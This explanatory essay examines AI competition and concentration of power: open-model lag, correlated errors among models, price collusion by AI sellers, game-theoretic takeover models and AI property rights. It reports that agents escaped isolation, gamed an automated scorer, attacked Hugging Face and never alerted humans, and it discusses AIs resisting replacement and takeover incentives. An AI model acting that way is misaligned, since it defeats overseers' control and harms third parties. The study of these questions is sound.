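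Testers sometimes run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and a badly configured host can lower the score. Bad configuration might explain part of the longer lag on private benchmarks, but it doesn't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers and first checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores.

The private lag is also closer to what the formula predicts. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, software improves by 10x a year, and both companies' compute grows nearly threefold a year, in line with growth in the cost of the largest training runs. The follower would then be about eight months behind. The inputs are too uncertain to confirm the private lag, but the result suggests that four months understates how far behind followers are.

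Whether the gap is growing or shrinking is less clear. Open-weight developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. DeepSeek then took only about four months to answer OpenAI's first reasoning model with R1. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap has grown since R1 appeared in January 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag has risen from three months to four. In hacking, by contrast, AISI found a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed.

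All these lags measure how long followers took to match older models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June 2026 that GLM-5.2's score on Artificial Analysis's index matched that of a closed model only 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 while the best closed model scored 60, and nobody could yet know how long open models would take to reach 60.

### What a leader can withhold

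A leader that wants to slow imitation can stop selling its best model. Followers then can't train on that model's answers, although they still benefit from published methods, former employees and cheaper compute. But the leader loses revenue, which it needs if the cost of staying ahead doubles every eight months. Anthropic takes a middle course by selling Fable widely and restricting Mythos.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, may show how restrictions affect a follower. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's front-end coding tests. In Arena's broader ranking of text answers, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, at 40% lower cost. But it trailed the leading American models in a joint test of hacking ability that UK AISI / CAISI published a week later.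 It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps on the simulated corporate network, while the leading models averaged 28.5. In a test of exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser, the leading models gained full control in an average of 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this would explain the uneven results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so anyone who trained a model on Fable's answers would get few examples of that skill. The testers had switched off such filters on the American models, which exposed abilities that ordinary customers and copiers can hardly reach.

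The explanation is plausible, but the accusation is unproven and the results could have other causes. Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking than into coding and chat. Hiding outputs also has a mixed record as a defence. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its first reasoning model, yet DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, though R1 did not fully catch up.

Better security can stop thieves from taking a finished model and slow the leak of unpublished methods, but it can't stop others from making the same discoveries themselves. If greater secrecy cut the software progress available to followers from 10x a year to 3x, a follower with a tenth of the compute would need 2.1 years instead of one to make up the difference. Leaders would cause this serious setback by keeping their methods secret, whether or not they kept selling their models.

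### Having the model without the chips to run it

A follower that matches the leader's capability may still be able to do far less with it. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone take up 2.8 terabytes, roughly the memory of 20 Nvidia H200 chips. A medium-sized company could rent that many chips, but few organisations have the data centres to run millions of instances.

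Cheaper training may remove only the smaller obstacle for competitors, because running a model can cost much more than training it. Goldstein and Salib estimate that training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion and serving ChatGPT's users costs around $5 billion. They conclude that training costs are too small a share to keep competitors out, but on their figures the larger cost of serving users would remain.

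Followers' models tend to be cheap to run. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro made less progress. A small stock of chips can do more work with models like these. But the leader can adopt the same efficiencies, especially when the follower publishes them.

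If two companies have equally good models and one has ten times as many chips, that company can run about ten times as many instances. Catching up in capability does not close that gap. Publishing a model's parameters can spread the capability without the follower owning the chips, because any company or government with a data centre can run the model for its own purposes. How widely the capability spreads then depends on how many companies and governments have data centres.

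## Whether many AI copies in many firms act as many independent parties

A bank, a hospital and a tax office can all rent copies of the same AI model. The copies work for organisations with different interests, but they share a design, habits and a supplier. Thousands of copies can therefore be counted as separate parties or, because they have one supplier, as a single party. The count matters because rivals can check one another only if they don't all fail or change sides together.

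### Unequal wealth as a guide to AI

In stories of AI takeover, an AI, or a group of AIs acting as one, wants a very different world from the one people want, hides this while it is weak, and seizes control once it is strong enough. Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote Epoch AI's essay on broad automation, objects that such an AI would do better through trade and law than through conquest. He also argues that it would probably never be strong enough to seize control, because other AIs of comparable power would exist.

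Barnett supports this with a *reference class*, a group of past cases used to estimate how likely a new one is. Wealth among people, revenue among businesses and power among nations all roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few members of the group hold much of the total. But one member rarely holds more than 80% of it, so he starts from a low probability that a single AI could easily take over the world.

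How reassuring this is depends on the number of actors. In the best-known Pareto pattern, the richest fifth hold 80% of the wealth. That fifth is more than 1.6 billion people if the actors are all of humanity, but only one company if they are five AI developers. An actor may also need much less than 80% to dominate. One with 40% of the world's power could prevail over a dozen smaller actors that failed to unite.

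One reader suggested comparing the influence of different biological species, which is less comforting. Humans decide what happens to almost every other large animal, even though they have never stopped fighting one another. Another reader pointed out that Spain conquered much of the Americas while also in conflict with England. Barnett answered that the colonisers and the people they conquered had separate legal systems and little shared history, whereas AIs would inherit human institutions.

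Wealth and revenue show how power divides among actors with roughly similar abilities under shared laws, so they are a reasonable guide to how AIs might divide power among themselves. The history of species shows what can happen when one group's abilities far exceed another's, which is closer to the relationship between very advanced AIs and people.

### What copies have in common

Some of Barnett's critics expect AIs to unite because they will be copies of one another. He replies that several companies will train models separately, and that owners will adapt even a single model by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on their own examples. He also sees no strong reason for copies to join forces. Their preferences may be *indexical*, referring to whoever holds them. If each copy wants its own task to succeed, two copies want different things, just as identical twins can compete for the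 same job.

Other critics expect AIs to unite because they will be very good at making agreements. Barnett thinks this ability will grow gradually, so people would see AIs coordinating more and more closely and could respond before the harm became extreme. One reader objected that developers already merge models by combining their parameters. Barnett replied that he meant the harder task of merging two agents into one that pursues a compromise between their values. Others doubted that visible warnings would lead to action, since the harms of climate change and ransomware have been obvious for years. Barnett gave more weight to the argument that AIs with an advantage over humans may expect to lose it soon, as people build better-controlled successors, and would then have a reason to use it quickly.

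Fine-tuning may separate copies less than Barnett suggests. Copies of a model start with the same *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds, and fine-tuning often leaves most of its general tendencies in place. A law firm and a hospital will train their versions on different documents, but if the original model tends to cheat when a task is impossible, both versions may do so too, even without communication or a shared goal. Someone planning a fraud has to find the few human employees who will go along with it, but a request that works on one copy will probably work on thousands.

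A company that rents out a model can also change every copy at once. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so much that the company began withdrawing it three days later. Neither change needed the agreement of the hundreds of millions of people who used ChatGPT. A provider, or an intruder in its systems, could install a hidden loyalty in the same way.

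### Whether one group of AIs would expose the others

AIs plotting across many firms would have to hide the plot from every one of those firms. Each company wants its AI systems to serve it, so it will watch them, probably with help from other AIs. Methods that let AIs trust one another could also help the people overseeing them. If AIs proved their intentions by letting one another inspect their internal workings, their owners could inspect those workings too. If they made plans by email, a security team could pose as an AI to learn the plan.

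Any group of AIs in the plot could also betray the rest. Humans could offer an informer a reward and back the promise with contracts and courts. AIs that planned to break the law could not give each other that kind of guarantee, and each would know that the others were willing to deceive.

This defence works only if humans make credible offers, and they may not think to do so in time. They might also be unable to judge an accusation once the technical arguments become too hard to follow. An AI may also have a reason to stay silent if it expects its developer to train similar successors. If it confesses, the developer will probably change how it trains models, but if it accepts a quiet shutdown, a later model may share its goals. Barnett agreed that similar training might produce similar goals, but added that this would weaken a common argument for pessimism, that an AI's values are a random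 draw from a huge space of possibilities.

Using AI systems to watch other AI systems also assumes that the watcher will notice what the other system gets wrong.

### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions from a Stanford leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

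Choosing models from different companies didn't always reduce agreement much. On the Stanford questions, sharing a developer raised agreement by only 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more. According to the study's regression, two models from different companies would agree about 74% of the time if each were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Origin mattered more in the Hugging Face data, where a shared developer and base architecture together added 14 points and the same increase in accuracy added 5.

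Statisticians can express this overlap as an effective number of independent opinions. If *n* models have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested six frontier models as judges that choose the better of two answers. Their average correlation was 0.44, which makes the six worth 1.9 independent judges. At that correlation, even a hundred judges would be worth only 2.2. Judges from different providers shared errors about as much as judges within Google's Gemini family did. Other tests gave similar results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) put a panel of nine at about 2.2 independent votes, and *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) put five models at 1.6.

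Models differed more across levels of ability. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, a frontier judge and an open-weight judge had an average correlation of only 0.07. A company could therefore get a more independent check from a weaker model, but that model might not be able to interpret what the stronger one was doing.

A majority vote can't remove errors that most of the voters share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. At least one model answered correctly on 98% of them, but the others often outvoted it.

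Correlated errors can make AI models look less independent than they are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. People working alone would show some of this correlation too, because when an event that seemed unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

Models that make the same mistakes also don't necessarily share the same aims. Two banks whose models misjudge the same loan still compete, though having two banks to choose from may make little difference to a borrower. Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring, with 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If every employer had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model,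 about 20% got none, which is what random rankings would produce with fewer than six employers. Some of this agreement is legitimate, because competent employers would all reject a clearly unsuitable applicant.

### AI sellers that keep prices high together

A company watches its AI systems for behaviour that harms the company. It has much less reason to object if they cooperate with a competitor's systems and profits rise. Pricing experiments test for this kind of cooperation, called *tacit collusion*, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without making an agreement.

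In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices in simulated markets. The models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, partly to avoid price wars. Small, apparently harmless changes to their instructions greatly affected how high prices went. This gives some support to Barnett's point about different owners, since each owner writes its own instructions. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), the models chose how much of several goods to produce and divided the market among themselves.

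Sellers in these early experiments usually ran the same model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested whether collusion would break down among models from different companies. In each market, four sellers set prices at the same time for 200 rounds. They could see recent prices and their own sales and profits, but they couldn't communicate, and their instructions were simply to maximise long-run profit. With a production cost of 1.00, the competitive price was 1.33 and a perfect cartel would have charged 2.05. In the short run, a seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others charged 2.05 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and reduce each of theirs to 0.08.

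Lee ran 20 markets for each of 11 combinations of models. Four copies of Claude captured 79% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have earned compared with competing firms. Four copies of Gemini captured 72%, and four copies of DeepSeek's model captured 24%. Four copies of OpenAI's GPT captured none, because their prices drifted so high that they lost customers.

Mixing models did not reduce collusion overall. Only markets with one seller from each of the four companies were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee also describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. In that experiment, outside enforcement reduced collusion, but telling the models not to collude did not.

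The sellers still competed over how to divide the profits. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the high price, while Claude and DeepSeek charged slightly less and earned more. So AI systems from competing companies can keep prices high for customers without merging, sharing values or sending each other messages. This is a good model of how many separate firms can fail to protect the public, but not of AI systems revolting against their owners, who gain from the high prices.

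The simulations behind these results used each company's cheapest models with very little reasoning, and more capable models might behave differently. But Lee cites a study of real German petrol stations that found a similar pattern with ordinary pricing software. Margins rose when both firms in a local market adopted it, but not when only one did.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skill. The company meant to isolate them from one another, but some found a way to leave each other messages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning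 and collaboration*.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. They sought data held by Hugging Face that might show them how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. The investigators describe only one agent that refused to take part at all. Between three and six considered alerting humans, but none did.

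The agents organised themselves in ways no single copy could have managed. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Agents also took risks for what they called the "collective", including experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks.

This counts against the idea that copies will mostly look after themselves, but doesn't refute it. Some of the volunteers believed they had already lost their chance of passing. At least one agent called off its own experiment because the experiment might spoil its result. The investigators had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and only 21 wanted to help other agents. Most seem to have cooperated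 because they faced the same obstacle.

The agents did not act as a single party either. They overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to wait and complained that other agents were reckless. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea on ethical grounds, and the first agent dropped it.

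The incident counts more heavily against the claim that one group of AIs would expose the others. Hundreds of agents recognised, or could easily have recognised, that the attack went beyond their task, and none reported it. But nobody had offered them a reward for reporting it, and some thought they had no way to reach a human. A company that provided a reporting channel and trained its models to use it might get a different result.

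There are other reasons not to generalise too far. All the agents had the same owner and similar tasks, so the incident doesn't show that copies working for rival banks would side with each other against the banks. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the 90% figure covers only those already using the message board. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some settings, which could explain part of their behaviour. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, even though copies of that model had joined the attack.

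Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process probably shut them down. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the rest. A single operator can stop hundreds of agents at once when they all run on its systems. If these agents had been running in a thousand companies' own data centres, each company would have had to stop its own.

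### Which unit to count

Barnett has compared counting AIs to counting ants, where the right unit can be the ant or the colony, depending on the question. If a thousand firms rent ten million copies of five models from four providers, the right unit could likewise be the firm, the copy, the model or the provider.

| Unit | Number | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | 10 million | How much work AI can do |
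| Owner | 1,000 | How many businesses give the copies competing instructions |
| Model | 5 | How many sets of dispositions and weaknesses are in use |
| Provider | 4 | How many organisations can change or withdraw the copies |

The number of AI copies is almost useless as a measure of how widely power is spread, because a provider that buys more chips and runs more copies adds capacity without adding an independent party.

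In ordinary competition, separately owned firms count as independent parties even if they rent the same model, because they still want each other's customers and their instructions can make its copies behave differently. But the pricing experiments show that separate ownership doesn't guarantee competitive results. These firms also have little protection against a provider that changes the model or cuts them off.

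The provider is the best default unit for counting independent parties when assessing whether one actor could come to dominate. It trains the model, decides on updates, and can monitor or stop the copies on its servers. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines is outside that control, so it counts as a separate party in this respect, although its copies keep any weaknesses the model came with. The number of independent providers could be smaller still if some share investors or cloud suppliers.

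Even the number of providers can overstate how many independent checks there are on AI systems' mistakes. The six frontier judges were worth about two independent ones, so a new supplier may not add a full check. The four companies that took turns at the top of the rankings Ramez Naam cites count as four parties at most, however many copies they rent out.

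## Trade and law as alternatives to conquest

Barnett's second objection to stories of AI takeover is that an AI system, or a group of them acting together, that could defeat everyone else might still gain more by leaving them alone. This objection applies even if rival AIs fail to hold one another back.

Barnett weighs what an AI would gain and lose from two ways of getting resources. It can attack, or it can become very rich legally by selling its work. An attack uses up resources and might fail, and the plan might leak, especially if it needs many allies. Human weakness would make people easy to defeat, but they would also pose little threat, so an AI would have less reason to defeat them, just as Jeff Bezos has no strong reason to rob a minimum-wage worker.

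If Barnett is right, an AI doesn't have to share human values to be useful to humans. Somebody could hire an AI that cares only about paperclips, and it would do the job well because it could spend its wages on paperclips.

Like Hanson, Barnett expects AIs to leave humans their place partly to protect institutions that AIs also rely on, which in his argument are property rights. An AI would eventually become obsolete too, so it might prefer a society that doesn't rob its obsolete members, much as today's workers leave pensioners' savings alone. Humans could then live on investments and pensions after their labour had lost most of its value. Barnett put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10%.

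One weakness in the argument about property is that a legal order can protect some groups and exclude others. In the nineteenth century, the United States took most of the land of Native American nations while its courts kept enforcing deeds and contracts among settlers. AIs could draw a similar line between themselves and humans. An AI that expects to become obsolete could support a rule that protects old AIs but not humans, because it does not expect to become human.

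### What a peaceful bargain gives the weaker side

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight, since both sides would do better to agree on a settlement and avoid the costs of war.

In his model, two sides dispute a prize worth 1. The stronger side wins all of it with probability *p*. War costs the stronger side *a* and the weaker side *b*, so the stronger side expects *p* − *a* from fighting and the weaker side expects 1 − *p* − *b*. A peaceful split that gives the stronger side a share *x* is better than war for both if

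*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*

The range of acceptable splits is *a* + *b* wide, so some deal beats war whenever war costs anything.

Suppose the prize is 100, the strong side wins 90% of the time, and each side loses 5 by fighting, whoever wins. The strong side expects 85 from war (90 − 5) and the weak side expects 5 (10 − 5), so any split that gives the strong side between 85 and 95 is better for both than war. If the strong side wins 99% of the time and each side loses only 0.5 by fighting, the splits that both prefer to war give the weak side between 0.5 and 1.5.

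| Strong side's chance of winning | Cost of war to each side | Strong side's share in peace | Weak side's share in peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (Fearon's example) | 20 | 30–70 | 30–70 |
| 90% | 5 | 85–95 | 5–15 |
| 99% | 0.5 | 98.5–99.5 | 0.5–1.5 |
| 99% | 5 | 94–100 | 0–6 |

In the last row, the weak side expects to lose 4 by fighting, so it would give up everything to avoid a war. The model predicts peace in all four cases, but the weak side may not get a decent share. If the strong side can make a final offer, it will leave the weak side barely more than the bottom of the range.

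Peace also depends on what each side already has. If the strong side would win 90% of the time but holds only 60 of the 100, it gains by attacking unless the other side hands over at least 25. AI systems currently own nothing. If they became much stronger than humans and had goals of their own, peace in this model would require a very large transfer of wealth to them. Barnett expects AIs to acquire that wealth lawfully, by earning it.

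Barnett thinks humans could become far richer even if AIs owned nearly everything. One percent of a world economy a thousand times the size of today's would be ten times current world output. Some of his critics care most about how most of the universe's resources are used, so to them a peaceful transfer of those resources to AIs with alien goals would be about as bad as a violent one.

### How bargaining breaks down

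Two sides can prefer the same deal to war and still fight, because they can't find the deal or can't trust each other to keep it.

A rapid shift in power can give the side that is losing power a reason to attack. Suppose humans and a group of AIs divide 100 units this year and another 100 next year. A war in either year would cost each side 5, and the winner of a war this year would take all 200 units. Humans would win 70% of the time this year, but only 10% of the time next year. If they fight now, they can expect 135 (70% of 200, minus 5). If they wait, the AIs could let them have all 100 this year, but next year would need to leave them only 5, which is what humans could then expect from fighting (10% of 100, minus 5). Waiting is therefore worth at most 105, so humans do better by attacking now.

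A 70–30 split in both years would give humans 140 and the AIs 60, and each side would prefer that to war. But the AIs can't commit to giving humans 70 next year, when they will be much stronger. Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. He cites German leaders in 1914, who were willing to risk war partly because they feared Russia's growing military power.

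In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies this model to AI and expects unusually large and sudden shifts in power. Some abilities appear abruptly as AI models grow, and self-improvement could speed up the shift. Slow shifts are less dangerous because the two sides can adjust their deal as they go. Some concessions also shift the balance of power themselves. For example, an AI that accepts an off switch is less able to refuse the next demand.

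Companies can trust contracts because courts enforce them, but no court can enforce a promise against an actor that can defeat everyone else. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this to countries racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The essay estimates that a country that built it alone would be more than 50% likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, after which it could break any treaty. Its rivals might be happy to let it have the technology if it could guarantee to share the benefits, but it can't, so they may attack first. Reliable lie detection for leaders might help, and so might an AI that refuses to help its own country subdue others.

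Promises are even harder to keep when striking first gives a large advantage. In the case where the strong side wins 90% of the time and each side loses 5 by fighting, suppose the strong side's chance of winning rises to 96% if it attacks first and falls to 84% if the other side does. The strong side now needs at least 91 to stay peaceful and the weak side needs at least 11, which adds up to 102, more than the whole prize of 100. Fearon doubts that this problem often causes wars by itself, because European states had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914. He thinks it more often narrows the range of deals and makes other problems worse.

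**Private information.** Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. If the weak side in the same example wrongly thinks it has a 30% chance of winning, it will demand at least 25, while the strong side demands at least 85. With costs of 5 each, the range of acceptable deals disappears once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 110%. With costs of 0.5 each, it disappears above 101%, so even a small misjudgement can rule out a deal.

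The two sides could share what they know, but each gets a better deal if it seems stronger than it is. Evidence can also lose its military value once the other side sees it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Japan couldn't tell Russia how it planned to win without making victory less likely.

Goldstein expects these problems to be worse between humans and AIs. They have no past wars with each other to learn from, and nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory. Many people may also assume that AIs will always be obedient, and so see no need to bargain with them. Between countries, satellites can help estimate the capacity of data centres, but they can't show which algorithms run there.

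Fearon's model measures the losses from war relative to the prize, so a large enough prize can make them negligible. One of Barnett's critics pointed out that an AI able to build machines around the Sun might not care if a war on Earth set it back 50 years. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so such an AI would have far more energy to gain elsewhere, but it would also give up almost nothing by leaving the Earth to humans.

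Much then depends on the AI's goals. If extra resources soon stop mattering to it, it may prefer a small, safe share to a gamble on everything. If more resources always help, it has less reason to settle for a small share. It may also see a risk that humans will build a rival AI with different goals. It could prevent that without killing anyone by controlling the supply of chips, but humans would then have lost control of their future.

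Some disputed issues seem impossible to divide, such as whether an AI should have an off switch. Fearon notes that the parties can usually add payments or draw lots, and Powell (2006) argues that such disputes are really commitment problems. After a lottery, for example, the loser would still have to honour the result.

None of these problems makes war inevitable. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

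### Why gains from trade do not guarantee a living wage

Barnett's argument doesn't depend on human labour staying valuable, but trade gives AIs more reason to keep the peace if people have something to sell. The usual reason to expect that they will is *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or inspect 10 buildings in an hour, while a human can produce one design or inspect one building. To do one inspection, the AI gives up 10 designs, but the human gives up only one. If the AI gives the human five designs per inspection, the human gets five designs an hour instead of one. The AI gives up five designs and saves enough time to make 10.

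The human in the example is guaranteed to gain from trade but may not earn enough to live on. Nobody will pay a person more for an inspection than an AI would charge. If an hour of AI time costs $10, the AI can do each inspection for $1, so the human can earn at most $1 an hour. If AI time is scarce and costs $1,000 an hour, the human can earn up to $100 an hour. Wages therefore depend on whether demand for AI work grows faster than the supply of chips and efficient models.

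Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that humans may stay better than AIs at some valuable tasks for a while. Even after AIs surpass them at those tasks, humans may keep a comparative advantage because AI labour will be so valuable elsewhere. This would give AIs a reason to trade with people for longer than many expect, but it would not prevent wages from falling very low.

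Horses are a discouraging precedent for workers replaced by machines. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. They could still do some work, but it was often worth less than their feed and care. Unlike horses, people can own property. Someone with shares in a data centre could live well without a wage, as long as the law protected those shares.

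The argument from comparative advantage also depends on each side keeping its own resources. Suppose AIs gain $2,000 a year by trading with a person, but could gain $5,000 a year by using the land and energy that support that person. If they could take the land and energy at little cost, they would gain more from taking than from trading. The person would then rely for protection on the law and the ability to enforce it, not on the value of their work.

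### Property and contract rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein argue that today's law pushes humans and AIs towards conflict. They consider AI systems with roughly human-level ability and goals that differ somewhat from people's. The law treats such a system as its developer's property. If its goals overlap with the developer's by 40%, the developer will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI can't achieve its goals once it is replaced, so it has reason to resist. Humans then have more reason to shut it down quickly, which gives the AI more reason to strike first.

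"AI Rights for Human Safety" models conflict between humans and AIs as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. The paper proposes giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. An AI might then trade a cancer treatment for computing power to use for its own goals.

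The table uses invented numbers to show how trade could change the choice. Each number is the payoff to the side making the choice.

| Choice | If the other side keeps the peace | If the other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace without trade | 3 | 0 |
| Keep the peace with trade | 10 | 0 |
| Attack | 4 | 1 |

Without trade, attacking is better whatever the other side does. With trade, keeping the peace is better if the other side does the same, because an attack would destroy a valuable partner. But attacking is still better for a side that expects an attack. Trade makes peace stable if each side trusts the other to want it, but doesn't create that trust.

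Salib and Goldstein consider other legal changes and find them weaker. Threatening to punish an AI does little if it already expects its developer to shut it down. A right not to be shut down benefits the AI only by making humans worse off, and humans can't credibly promise to respect it as AIs grow more powerful. Humans and AIs also can't rely on a single contract not to destroy each other, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Ordinary contracts are each small enough for a court to enforce, and billions of them could make peace very valuable to both sides.

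Salib and Goldstein suggest that trade may be why economically interdependent countries are less likely to go to war. But trade has not prevented some very large wars. Germany was Russia's biggest trading partner in 1913, and the two countries were at war a year later.

A common objection to giving AIs property rights is that humans might not respect those rights for long. If AIs came to own over 95% of all capital within a few years but had no vote, governments would be tempted to tax or seize it. AIs that expected this would have a reason to act first. Giving AIs votes would create another problem, because an AI could multiply its votes by copying itself. Barnett took this objection more seriously than most arguments that AIs would take over violently, and replied that institutions should adapt gradually so that no group gains by overthrowing them.

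AI systems might also obey the law while they are weak, use their rights to gather wealth and allies, and then break it once nobody can punish them. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power partly for this reason. A system that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking. Goldstein likewise accepts that bargaining models stop applying when differences in power are extreme, and compares the situation to humans stepping on anthills.

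Competition could weaken the proposal even while AIs remain moderately powerful. If many copies of a model offer the same service, its price will fall towards the cost of running them. Customers would then get most of the gains from trade, and the AIs would lose little if it stopped. Developers would also have a reason to oppose these rights, because they would have to give up income for AIs to earn more.

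### When a takeover attempt would pay

People who disagree about trade and conquest often have AIs of very different strength in mind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this easier to see by listing conditions an AI must meet to rationally attempt a takeover. It must be able to make and carry out complex plans, consider takeover among its options, and care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period. An AI whose only goal is to fetch coffee in the next five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a year. The AI's incentives must also favour attempting a takeover.

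Those incentives depend on how likely the takeover is to succeed, how much the AI would gain compared with its best peaceful option, how bad failure would be, and how strongly it objects to the necessary actions, such as lying or killing. In a simplified version, let success be worth *T* to the AI, failure *F* and the best peaceful option *B*, and let *I* be the cost to the AI of doing things it objects to. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is greater than

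(*B* + *I* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*)

If success is worth 100 and failure is worth 0, the required chance varies widely.

| The AI's situation | Best peaceful option | Cost of objectionable actions | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its developer is about to shut it down | 0 | 0 | Above 0% |
| It earns little by trading | 10 | 0 | Above 10% |
| It earns little but strongly objects to harming people | 10 | 30 | Above 40% |
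| It earns a lot by trading | 90 | 0 | Above 90% |

Salib and Goldstein want to move AIs from the top row to the bottom one. Training an AI to object to deception and violence could help even if the AI had little to gain from trade. But if takeover were almost certain to succeed, even the well-paid AI in the bottom row would gain by trying. Even a 1% chance of success would be enough to tempt an AI if lawful trade offered it only 1% of what it could get by taking over.

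Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on takeover being very easy. An AI with many routes to power may respond to a rule against lying or killing by just looking for another route, or for a form of deception that its own definition of lying doesn't cover. But if its only route requires hacking data centres or lying to people, even imprecise training against those actions might be enough to stop it.

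AIs may eventually become strong enough to take over easily, and at that point the price of their labour won't protect anyone. Carlsmith thinks the incentives of weaker, earlier systems still matter a great deal, because those systems could help people improve security and make later systems safer. He is more optimistic about preventing a single AI from gaining the power to take over than about preventing a group of AIs with different values from gaining it together. Rivalry makes it harder for one AI to take over alone, but it does little to protect humans if the rivals can agree on how to divide what humans own.

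## Returns to scale and winner-take-all markets in AI

Competition can restrain AI developers only while there are several of them. Some economists and legal scholars expect the number to fall, perhaps to one, even without theft, conquest or a sudden breakthrough. AI is expensive to create and cheap to use, and markets for such products often end up with very few suppliers.

*Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (Narechania, 2022) made an early version of this case before ChatGPT appeared. A *natural monopoly* is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more firms could, such as a city's water supply. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) looked at the whole AI supply chain, including chips and cloud computing, and found heavy concentration in several parts.

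### Why one supplier could be cheapest

Economists test for natural monopoly by asking whether costs are *subadditive*. If *C*(*Q*) is the cost of producing a quantity *Q*, costs are subadditive when

*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

however two firms divide the output between them. AI models seem to fit. Suppose training a model costs *F* and answering each request costs *c*. One firm that answers every request pays *F* + *cQ*. Two firms that each train a model pay 2*F* + *cQ* between them, because they pay for training twice. The single firm's average cost, *c* + *F*/*Q*, also keeps falling as it gains customers.

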